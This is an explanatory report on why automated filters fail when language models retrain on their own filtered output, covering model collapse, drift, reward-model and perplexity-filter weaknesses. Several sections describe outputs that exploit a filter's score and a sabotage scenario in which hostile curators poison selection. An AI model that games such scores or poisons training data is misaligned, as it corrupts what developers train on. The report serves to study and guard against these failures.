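# Why automated quality filters fail on drifting self-generated training data

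## How does a model train on its own filtered output?

A language model can learn from text it wrote itself. Its developers sample many texts from the model, screen them automatically, train the model on those that pass, and repeat the procedure with the updated model. The method is attractive because good human-written text is scarce and expensive, while a model can produce more text in a day than a team of people could read in a year. At that volume, nobody reads most of the training data, so its quality depends on the automatic screening.

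In this report, the *generator* is the model that writes candidate texts and then trains on the accepted ones. The *filter* is any automatic rule or model that accepts, rejects or ranks the candidates.

### Language models and sampling

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

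p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. If "mat" has a probability of 0.3 after "the cat sat on the", about three in ten samples will continue with "mat". Because each draw is random, a single prompt can yield thousands of different answers.

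Training adjusts a model to assign higher probability to the texts in its training set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual objective as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of the training text. This objective does not distinguish good text from bad. Pre-training applies the objective to an enormous general corpus, and fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set.

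### The training cycle in symbols

Write pₜ for the generator in round t and a(x) for the probability that the filter accepts a text x. For a strict rule, a(x) is always 0 or 1. The accepted texts then follow the distribution

qₜ(x) = pₜ(x) · a(x) / Zₜ

where Zₜ is the share of all outputs that the filter accepts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The developers fit the next generator, pₜ₊₁, to samples from qₜ, and the next round begins.

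Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, 40% are wrong and 10% are empty remarks. The filter accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the wrong ones and half of the empty ones. The accepted data are then 83% correct, 7% wrong and 9% empty. The share of correct answers has risen a lot, but the share of empty remarks has barely fallen, and they now outnumber the wrong answers.

If every generator fitted its data perfectly and the filter never changed, pₜ(x) would be proportional to p₀(x) · a(x)ᵗ. A text that always passes would double in probability each round relative to one that passes half the time, a 1,024-fold increase after ten rounds. Even modest differences in acceptance would therefore eventually outweigh differences in the original generator's probabilities.

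Many filters rank texts instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the mathematics is similar. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a curator draws several candidates, picks one with a probability that grows with its score r(x), and trains the next model only on the picks. With many candidates per pick, the update becomes

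pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over pₜ).

If r is an output's score, the average of exp(r) provably climbs towards its maximum over the rounds while its variance falls to zero, so all the probability ends up on the top-scoring outputs. This proof covers only the score, not the quality of the text. Most of the trouble with filters arises because a high score doesn't always mean good text.

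### Kinds of filter

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given language model, and the simplest perplexity filters reject text that scores too high. Repetition filters count repeated words, phrases or documents and reject whatever exceeds a threshold.

A *reward model* gives each output a score. Developers train it on preference comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two outputs. How developers use the scores also affects which prompts stay in the training set. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt retains every prompt, including one whose best answer scores only 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall includes two answers to one prompt and drops the prompt whose best answer scores 0.6.

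A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs according to instructions in its prompt. An *answer checker* tests an answer against a reference solution, a set of unit tests or the result of running a program.

### Drift, KL divergence and degenerate output

*Drift* is the change in the generator's output distribution from one round to the next. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports drift in a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. Once the system began revising its own failed proofs, the distribution of its failures shifted, and its developers repeatedly retrained it to keep its repair skills matched to the new errors.

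The usual measure of such a shift is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between a distribution P and a reference Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts more probability where Q had little. Suppose 5% of a generator's answers open with "Great question", and 10% do after a round of training. Counting only whether answers open with the phrase, and using natural logarithms, the divergence of the new generator from the old is 0.02. If the share rises to 60% instead, the divergence is 1.14.

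*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, for a strict accept-or-reject filter, the divergence of the accepted text from the generator equals −log Zₜ, where Zₜ is the fraction of outputs accepted. The divergence is 0.69 for a filter that keeps half of all outputs and 4.6 for one that keeps one in a hundred. With a stricter filter, the next generator's target is therefore further from the current generator.

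*Degenerate output* is text that is no longer useful as training data. Examples include a paragraph that repeats one sentence, a stock phrase in place of an answer, the answer "7" to every sum, and a fluent proof that cites a made-up theorem. Some of these are easy to spot by counting words, but the fluent proof is not.

### Four versions of self-training

In repeated pre-training, text from one generation of models enters the corpus for the next. The filter screens whole documents, often with a neural classifier that scores their educational value. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes such classifiers as part of modern pipelines and reports that the field has adopted synthetic text at scale. This text is usually tied more closely to human documents than it would be in a pure loop. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*,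 Yu and Xiong (2026) had a generator rewrite human documents and rewarded it for quality, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model in training. They updated the generator whenever that model stopped improving. The method extracted 3.4 to 5.2 times as much value from the human text as plain repetition did, and they found no collapse of the distribution. However, their generator was separate from the model being trained, and every output was based on a human document.

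Expert iteration is the most common version in mathematics and programming. Developers sample solutions to a set of problems, keep those that pass a check, fine-tune on them and sample again. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses it to shorten proofs in Lean, a formal language whose compiler verifies every step. In each round the model writes four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs, the compiler identifies the shortest correct one, and the model trains on those that are at least a fifth shorter than the original. Other systems combine filters. *AuXSpec* (2026), which translates descriptions of programs into formal specifications, uses a compiler and a judge, which together accepted 4,960 of 12,225 attempts over three rounds. An attempt can include many repairs, and the judge's reasons for a rejection go into the prompt for the next repair, so the generator adapts to the judge even before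 training. Gains tend to come early. *OptProver* (2026) shows the largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones afterwards, as the unsolved problems become harder.

When a compiler can't settle which answer is better, developers often use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A judge model compares pairs of the generator's answers, the comparisons train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which the judge compares answers using written principles. Cost explains much of RLAIF's spread: Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. He also warns that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while those of models are consistent but more biased. RLAIF need not discard any text, but a low score works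 as a soft rejection because it makes similar answers less probable. Ferbach and colleagues showed that t rounds of their idealised curation give the same distribution as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t on KL divergence from the starting model, so more rounds of filtering are equivalent to a weaker penalty and let the model move further from its starting point.

In self-play, the model also writes the tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose small programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python serves as the filter. It runs each proposed program to establish that the puzzle is valid, and later checks the solver's answer. The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never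 solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys ways for self-play systems to judge answers without running a program. For example, SPICE draws its questions and reference answers from documents, while Agent0 treats the majority answer among the model's own samples as correct. Agent0's method is called a *self-agreement reward*, and it has no outside check on the answer.

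### What happens without a filter

The case for filtering came from experiments that trained models on unfiltered output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened from 20 to 28. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues called this decline *model collapse* and divided it into an early stage, when rare material disappears, and a late stage, when the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

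The cause is partly sampling error. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a thousand samples. If the next model learns only from those samples, the token's probability becomes zero and it can never return. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed this loss in a simple model that predicts the next token from counts. With n samples per generation, the expected diversity, measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each generation. For n = 100, it halves about every 69 generations. Eventually one token has all the probability, and each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. They describe this fully synthetic loop as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

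By 2024 researchers disagreed about both how far the worst case applies in practice and what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions count any rise in error, others only a rise without limit, and others the loss of rare data or the appearance of text unlike anything in the original data. The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team cited the same figure as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that many experiments delete all earlier data after every round, which no leading developer does. They still considered the loss of rare data a real danger.

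The stronger view still appears in recent papers. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stall a model's progress, and Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call recovery from collapse nearly impossible. This is hard to reconcile with current practice, since according to Lambert, leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance. Later work points to a condition that explains much of the disagreement, which is whether a model still receives information, directly or through other models, from a stable source. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, prove that collapse depends on this condition for several standard statistical models. They define collapse as error well above that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.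 Human text is one stable source. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a 10% share of human text kept a small model stable through 50 rounds. Below, model collapse means any loss of quality or diversity from repeated training on model-written data.

Filtering is the standard remedy when training relies mostly on synthetic data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *Beyond Model Collapse*, using a model that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with known correct answers. The model's most direct answer was correct to within 1% in 20.2% of cases, but at least one of its 50 leading candidates was correct in 60.4%. The model often generated a correct answer, but something had to select it. On this task and on news summaries, models trained on unselected output were worse than the model that generated it, while those trained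 on output selected by imperfect filters could be better. Lambert also associates collapse with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and lists strong quality filters among the measures that largely prevent it.

Feng and colleagues' theory assumes a generator with a fixed error rate, but in the repeated cycle the generator changes every round, towards whatever the filter accepts. When Ferbach and colleagues ran their loop on a standard set of small photographs, using a classifier's confidence as the score, retraining amplified the score's biases along with everything else that scored well.

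## Why can a filter that works in the first round fail in later rounds?

Developers measure a filter's accuracy on outputs from a particular generator. Training then changes the generator, so the measurement may no longer hold. The generator may produce more bad outputs, so more get through even if the filter's error rates stay the same. The filter may also make more mistakes on outputs unlike those it was tested on. Errors the filter misses enter the training data, and the next generator produces more of them. A filter that scores outputs one at a time also has no information about the whole set, so it can accept a thousand near-copies of a single good answer.

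These four causes often act together, but fixing one may not fix another. For example, retraining the filter on fresh outputs can bring its error rates back down, but it won't restore variety to a set of good answers that are all alike.

### Bad outputs become more common

Two numbers describe the accuracy of an accept-or-reject filter. The *true-accept rate*, φ, is the share of good outputs that it lets through, and the *false-accept rate*, ψ, is the share of bad outputs that it lets through. If a share p of the generator's outputs is bad, the bad share of the accepted data is

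pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ)

A filter with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.1 accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If 20 of every 100 outputs are bad, it accepts 72 good outputs and 2 bad ones, so 2.7% of the accepted data is bad. If 60 of every 100 are bad, it accepts 36 good outputs and 6 bad ones, so 14.3% of the accepted data is bad. The bad share rises about fivefold even though the filter's error rates stay the same.

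The share of bad outputs can rise even while the generator improves. In expert iteration, the problems that remain unsolved get harder over time, as they did for *OptProver*, and attempts at harder problems fail more often. This rise is at least easy to detect. In the example, the filter's pass rate drops from 74% to 42%, which should prompt someone to inspect the data.

### Error rates change with the generator

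Now suppose the generator starts producing bad outputs that the filter rarely rejects, and ψ, the fraction of bad outputs accepted, rises to 0.7. If 60 of every 100 outputs are bad, the filter accepts 36 good ones and 42 bad ones, so 53.8% of the training data is bad. The overall acceptance rate is 78%, close to the original 74%, so monitoring it would no longer reveal the problem.

Feng and colleagues proved how much bad data a model can tolerate in a simplified version of this situation. The task is to assign one of two equally common labels to points from, for instance, two overlapping Gaussian clouds. A generator labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong, a filter discards some of them, and a linear classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the result depends only on whether p is above or below a breakdown point:

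p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every test point if p is below p*, but if p is above p*, it learns the labels backwards and disagrees on every one.

The breakdown point is the value of p at which bad labels make up half of the accepted data, so the theorem works like a majority vote. With φ = 0.9, the breakdown point is 0.90 when ψ = 0.1 and falls to 0.56 when ψ rises to 0.7. A generator that is wrong 60% of the time is therefore usable with the original filter but harmful with the degraded one.

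The switch is this abrupt only under strong assumptions. There are only two labels, so every wrong label is the opposite of the right one, and errors reinforce each other instead of being spread across several wrong labels. The filter's decision on each example must be independent of its decisions on the others, and in the simple form of the theorem φ and ψ are the same for both labels. With finite data, the switch becomes gradual.

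Feng and colleagues checked the finite case in simulations. They trained generators on 100, 300 or 900 real points, filtered the generators' labels with linear classifiers of varying accuracy, and trained final models on up to 100,000 accepted points. A perfect filter gave results as good as real data, and the other filters ranked in order of their breakdown points. Surprisingly, with a weak filter whose decision boundary was 15 degrees off, a model trained on about 10,000 accepted points did better than one trained on more.

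They also tested the formula on the eigenvalue task, using an exact check that they weakened to accept a chosen share of the wrong answers along with every correct one. Without filtering, a model trained on ten million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, was still worse than the generator. With the exact check, accuracy nearly doubled. The filter stopped helping at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the theory's prediction, although the theory puts the threshold at the generator's error rate, about 0.8. The theory seems too pessimistic here, perhaps because eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways and the errors partly cancel out.

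All these tests cover a single round with fixed φ and ψ. The rise of ψ to 0.7 is therefore an illustration and not a measurement. But the same theory shows how a rise can come about. When the filter is itself a linear classifier, and accepts a label only if it would have assigned the same one, φ and ψ depend on three angles: between the generator and the truth, between the filter and the truth, and between the generator and the filter. The error rates therefore belong to the pair, and training changes one member of the pair. (Feng and colleagues use this dependence to explain why a stronger model's perplexity scores selected news summaries no better than chance.)

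Suppose the data points are spread evenly around the origin, and the generator's and filter's boundaries are each tilted 15 degrees from the correct boundary, in perpendicular directions. Each then mislabels about 8% of the points, and the filter accepts about 30% of the generator's errors. If training turns the generator's boundary until it coincides with the filter's, both are exactly as accurate as before, but the filter now accepts all of the generator's errors because it makes the same ones.

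### Missed errors multiply

A filter's overall error rate can rise even if its acceptance rate for each kind of output stays the same. Suppose that 90% of a generator's outputs are good, 9% are ordinary bad outputs, and 1% are exploits, meaning a type of bad output that tends to score well. The filter accepts 10% of the good outputs, 40% of the exploits, and none of the ordinary bad outputs. If each new generator copies the accepted data exactly, the ratio of exploits to good outputs quadruples in every round.

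| Round | Share of outputs accepted | Good outputs in the accepted data | Exploits in the accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 8.1% | 91.9% |

In the first round, the filter removes all the ordinary bad outputs and raises the share of good ones from 90% to 95.7%, so anyone who tested only this round would conclude that the filter works. By the second round, the good share has fallen below the original 90%, and in the fourth, exploits begin to outnumber good outputs. Meanwhile, the acceptance rate more than triples, as it would if the generator were improving.

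The false-accept rate also jumps, from 4% in the first round to 40% from the second round on. Most bad outputs in the first round are of the ordinary kind, which the filter can catch. Filtering removes these, so every bad output in later rounds is an exploit. The breakdown point drops from 0.71 to 0.20.

In small rounds, chance can prevent this. A round of 100 outputs has a 67% chance of accepting no exploits, and under exact copying the exploit would then never return. In a round of 10,000 outputs, about 40 exploits pass the filter. Larger rounds make both rare good material and rare exploits less likely to disappear.

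A general formula lies behind the table. Let g(x) be any measure of an output's true quality, a(x) the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z the overall acceptance rate. Then

(average of g in the accepted data) = (average of g in the generator's outputs) + Cov(g, a) / Z

The covariance is positive if better outputs are more likely to pass, and negative if they are less likely to. It depends on the outputs the generator currently produces. In the example, it is positive in the first round, when the filter can still reject ordinary bad outputs, and negative in every later round.

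Ferbach and colleagues proved a related result for their curation loop, in which outputs with a high score r(x) are more likely picks. With K candidates per pick, the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest score within the original generator's reach. In their case the quantity that drives the selection is also the quantity they measure. The covariance of something with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average never falls, and it rises fastest when the outputs differ most in score. True quality has no such guarantee. The number of candidates limits the speed of the change, since no output can become more than K times as probable in one round, however high its score.

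What happens when part of the selection follows a different score? Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the theory to this case. They had sabotage in mind. A share m of the people who choose among a model's outputs work for a competitor and choose by a hostile score s(x), while everyone else chooses by genuine preference, r(x). With many candidates per choice, the update becomes

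pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − m) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r)) + m · exp(s(x)) / (average of exp(s))]

and the average of exp(r) changes in each round by

(1 − m) · Var(exp(r)) / (average of exp(r)) + m · Cov(exp(r), exp(s)) / (average of exp(s)).

The average genuine preference score keeps rising if the two scores have a positive covariance, but it may oscillate or fall if the covariance is negative. This result doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it also applies to a pipeline in which a badly designed filter makes a share m of the selections. The covariance depends on the current generator, so a flawed score that correlates positively with quality in the first round may correlate negatively with it later.

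Wei and Zhang tested this with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated users had a fixed order of preference, with airplanes first and cars second. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected from them. When the users chose honestly, the generator produced more and more airplanes. When a targeted attack reversed 20% of the comparisons, the generator eventually produced mainly images from the three least popular classes. Reversing 20% of the comparisons at random did much less damage, and the generator still made a reasonable number of airplanes and cars, although the results varied a lot from run to run.

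So the number of errors matters less than whether they are all biased in the same direction. Developers can't tell random errors from systematic ones using a single accuracy figure. Inspecting a few outputs might not help either, because the quality of individual images did not noticeably decline, even under attack.

### The whole set narrows

Repeated filtering can also do harm even when every accepted output is good. Suppose that half of a generator's good answers show their steps and half are brief, and that the filter accepts 90% of the answers with steps and 80% of the brief ones. If each new generator reproduces the mix of styles in the accepted data, answers with steps make up 76% of the good answers after ten rounds and 91% after twenty. The filter's true-accept rate rises from 0.85 towards 0.90, so its accuracy figures don't show that one style is disappearing.

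If a filter judges each output independently and accepts output x with probability a(x), it accepts a whole batch with probability a(x₁) · a(x₂) · a(x₃) · … A hundred copies of one answer are therefore as likely to pass as a hundred different answers with the same individual scores. To treat the two batches differently, a filter would have to compare outputs with each other.

In theory, a filter could avoid narrowing the set by giving every good output the same chance of being accepted. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, for example, outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions. But exact ties are unlikely when scores are finely graded. Even with a perfect tie, the random loss of rare material that Seddik and colleagues analyzed would continue, because a filter can't accept an output that the generator no longer produces.

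Ferbach and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show both deliberate and accidental narrowing. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes crowded out the other nine classes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, the proportions of the ten classes drifted further apart with every round. That score isn't designed to favor any class, but it is higher for some classes than for others.

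Adding real data kept the classes roughly equal when real images made up two thirds of each training set, and the average score still rose for a time before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the generator can move from the real distribution, measured by KL divergence. The limit applies when the selected synthetic data make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates in each choice. That means less than half for choices between two candidates and less than a tenth for choices among ten, so the guarantee requires a larger share of real data when selection is stricter.

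Real data limits how far a bad filter can move the generator, but it doesn't correct the filter. When Wei and Zhang mixed real images into their attacked data in varying proportions, the output moved back towards the real mix of classes, not towards the users' preferences. This is consistent with their theory, which guarantees that the generator will do better than the real data only if the hostile and genuine scores have a positive covariance.

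### Retraining converges to the filter's center

If the filter never changes, where does the generator end up? Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, answered this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from a list of features x by means of a vector of coefficients. The true coefficients are θ*. The filter has its own coefficients, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a data point if y is close enough to its own prediction:

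|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets the strictness of the filter and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the filter's bias. In each round the current model generates values of y, the filter discards some, and Yi and colleagues fit a new model to the rest.

Suppose a model estimates an average and generates samples in a bell curve around its estimate. The filter keeps the samples between a and b, and their average becomes the next estimate. If the current estimate is below the midpoint of the interval, the filter cuts off more of the lower tail than the upper one, and the estimate moves up. If it is above the midpoint, it moves down. It stops moving only at the midpoint, (a + b)/2. The true average affects only the first estimate, which comes from the original data.

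Yi and colleagues' theorem extends this to many dimensions. For some constant ρ below 1, the expected squared distance after k rounds satisfies

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + (sampling noise)

If the number of accepted samples grows without bound, the noise term vanishes and the model converges to θ_c, regardless of the true value. A stricter filter only makes it converge to θ_c faster.

An example without noise shows why the early rounds can be misleading. Suppose the truth is 0, the filter's center is 0.3, the model's first estimate is −1, and each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the center by 0.7. The first five estimates are −1, −0.61, −0.34, −0.15 and −0.01, so the error has almost disappeared after four rounds. But the estimates keep moving towards the filter's center. The next two are 0.08 and 0.15, and the error continues to grow towards 0.3. By the filter's standard,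 the model improves in every round, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

Even a lenient filter can cause this. In the version with a single number, a filter that keeps everything within 1.8 standard deviations of its center accepts 93% of outputs once the model is close to that center, but it still multiplies the model's remaining distance from the center by about 0.7 each round.

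Whether the final result is a failure depends on the starting point. A final error of 0.3 is much better than an initial error of 1, but worse than an initial error of −0.2. The same filter can therefore help a weak generator and harm a strong one. Yi and colleagues describe the gain in early rounds as a trade-off in which filtering removes some of the random error that the model inherited from its small original data set, but adds some of the filter's systematic error. Their results vary smoothly with the size of the filter's bias, without the sudden switch in Feng and colleagues' theorem.

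A filter with only one limit does worse. If it rejects everything above b and nothing below, the estimate has no midpoint to settle at. Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate will eventually fall below any given value. Many practical rules are one-sided, including any that reject text only when its perplexity is too high.

In simulations of linear regression over 60 rounds, models with a biased filter did converge to the filter's center, and models with an unbiased filter consistently outperformed those without one. Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on only 500 real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The filter was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version learned from 60,000 real images. In each round, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that the filter rated most realistic. If they had selected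 from all digits together, the ones that are easiest to draw would have dominated the selection, the same narrowing that Ferbach and colleagues observed.

After 40 rounds the generator reached an FID of 21.17, with most of the gain coming early. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56, while retraining without a filter severely degraded the generator. Weaker filters, trained on fewer real images, brought smaller gains that stopped sooner, and some made the generator worse. The experiment is fair evidence that a filter can improve a generator by using what it learned from real images the generator never had. When Yi and colleagues started with a generator trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve the FID.

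In 50-round runs, Yi and colleagues also tracked a less favorable measure, a bound on how improbable real test images were under the model. It improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images per round changed the speed of the early improvement but hardly affected the final value. The filter favored realistic-looking digits and disproportionately rejected kinds that the generator drew poorly, so the digits kept getting sharper while the model covered less of the real variety of handwriting.

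The language-model experiment doesn't test the prediction of late failure. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they had it summarize the training articles and kept the best eighth of its summaries for retraining. Quality rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting point. But the filter scored each summary by its word overlap with the human-written one, and the final test used the same measure. A filter with access to the reference answers has little bias to pass on, at least by that measure. The evidence for a late reversal therefore comes from the regression theory and simulations and from one of the two measures in the image experiment.

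### Even an exact filter changes the data

The filter in Yi and colleagues' theory does harm because it is biased. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied linear regression with an unbiased filter, which measures the exact error of every generated answer and accepts those with an error of at most a tolerance δ. They found that tightening the tolerance can still make the resulting model worse.

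A filter can fail in later rounds because of which questions it keeps. The error in a generated answer combines the model's systematic error on that question with random sampling noise, which Sheen and Zhou compare to the temperature setting of a language model. If the noise is small, an answer passes only when the model was already nearly right. The filter therefore selects questions that the model answers well, and the accepted data contain little information about where the model goes wrong. For example, if a model solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems, and developers give it a thousand of each, the accepted solutions are all correct, but only a tenth of them are about geometry.

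This effect doesn't arise in Yi and colleagues' analysis, because they fix the directions of the questions in advance and keep the same number of accepted samples for each. Sheen and Zhou draw the questions at random and let the filter determine the mix.

More noise can help, up to a point. When the noise is larger than the model's systematic error, some answers land near the truth by chance, even on questions the model usually gets wrong. A tight filter keeps these answers, and training on them corrects the model. The error inherited from the original model is then multiplied by about (δ/σ)⁴, where δ is the filter's tolerance and σ is the size of the noise. A tolerance of half the noise level cuts the inherited error to roughly one sixteenth, ignoring constants. When the noise is smaller than the tolerance and both are below the model's typical error, the inherited error stays about as large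 as it would be without a filter.

In a simulation with 20 coefficients, 2,000 original data points and three million synthetic ones, the error was lowest at an intermediate noise level, whether the filter was tight or loose. When Sheen and Zhou froze half of the coefficients, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, an intermediate filter tolerance could also work best. A loose filter let in inaccurate answers, while a very tight one left too few answers to average out the errors from the frozen half.

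Sheen and Zhou found a similar pattern on real data. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, and the filter accepted a generated rating if it was within a set tolerance of a human one. They trained a linear model on top of a fixed sentence encoder, first on 2,048 pairs and then on the accepted portion of 32,000 synthetic ratings. Of the 11 tolerances they tested, an intermediate one gave the lowest test error, whether they updated all the coefficients or half of them. However, the filter was not exact because the human ratings are noisy, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the result.

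Over repeated rounds, if the noise σ is at least as large as the initial error and the tolerance δ is small enough relative to σ, each round provably multiplies the contribution of the initial error by a factor proportional to (δ/σ)⁴. Halving the tolerance makes that factor sixteen times smaller. The remaining error comes from sampling and doesn't build up over the rounds. But if the tolerance is large relative to the noise, progress is provably slow however many samples there are. Removing a fixed share of the initial error takes a number of rounds at least proportional to (δ/σ)², so a tolerance of ten times the noise level requires on the order of a hundred rounds.

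These bounds assume that the noise is the same in every round. If selection also makes the generator's answers less varied, σ falls while δ stays where the developers set it. An unchanged and perfectly accurate filter would then correct less of the remaining error in each round.

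## Why do perplexity filters accept degenerate text?

A perplexity filter is easy to run because it needs only one pass of a language model over each candidate, with no reference answers, human comparisons or test programs. Rejecting high-perplexity text removes garbled sentences, encoding errors and random strings of words, but not a sentence repeated forty times, because language models give repeated text a high probability.

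### Repetition lowers perplexity

For a text x of m tokens, the perplexity under a model p is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose a generator writes a ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.1 per token, then repeats it three times. The model predicts each token of the copies with a probability of 0.9. The average negative log-probability of the 40 tokens is (10 × 2.303 + 30 × 0.105) / 40 = 0.655, so the perplexity of the whole text is exp(0.655), or about 1.9. A filter that rejects everything above 5 would discard the original sentence, which has a perplexity of 10, but keep the repetitive text. With more copies, the perplexity approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.1, regardless of the sentence's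 content.

Repeated text is predictable because language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments showing that the more often a sentence already appears in the text, the more likely the model is to write it again. In one experiment, about 74% of continuations ended in repetition when the model always chose the most probable next token. The same tendency that makes a generator loop therefore leads a perplexity filter to give the loop a good score.

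In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, appended copies of the last few tokens to each, and scored the results with GPT-2 large, a 2019 model.

| Tokens appended | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last ten tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
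| Last ten tokens, 3 times | 14 | 0% |
| Last ten tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The averages exaggerate the effect because a few very short passages with enormous scores dominate them. This is how the average in the second row could fall even though perplexity rose for most passages. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity regardless of their content. Still, adding three copies of the last ten tokens lowered the perplexity of every passage.

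The length of a passage can determine whether a perplexity filter accepts it. One sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77 and the next had 188, but the two together had 61. A filter with a limit of 70 would reject each sentence separately but accept the pair. In a related test, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

Low perplexity and repetition also go together in newer models. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had the open model Pythia-6.9B continue passages from technical Wikipedia articles. They counted six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.2, which concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens, raised the count on genetics prompts from 1,337 to 8,787 and produced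 more repetition.

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) altered the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, while it answered 200 prompts. At one setting, one answer in ten collapsed into a loop, yet perplexity was only 1.15 times normal. It was 1.13 times normal when a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen scoring its own text. Both figures cover all the answers at that setting, so the low scores of the loops may have offset higher scores elsewhere. Several milder settings made the model's phrasing more generic without causing loops, and lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times normal.

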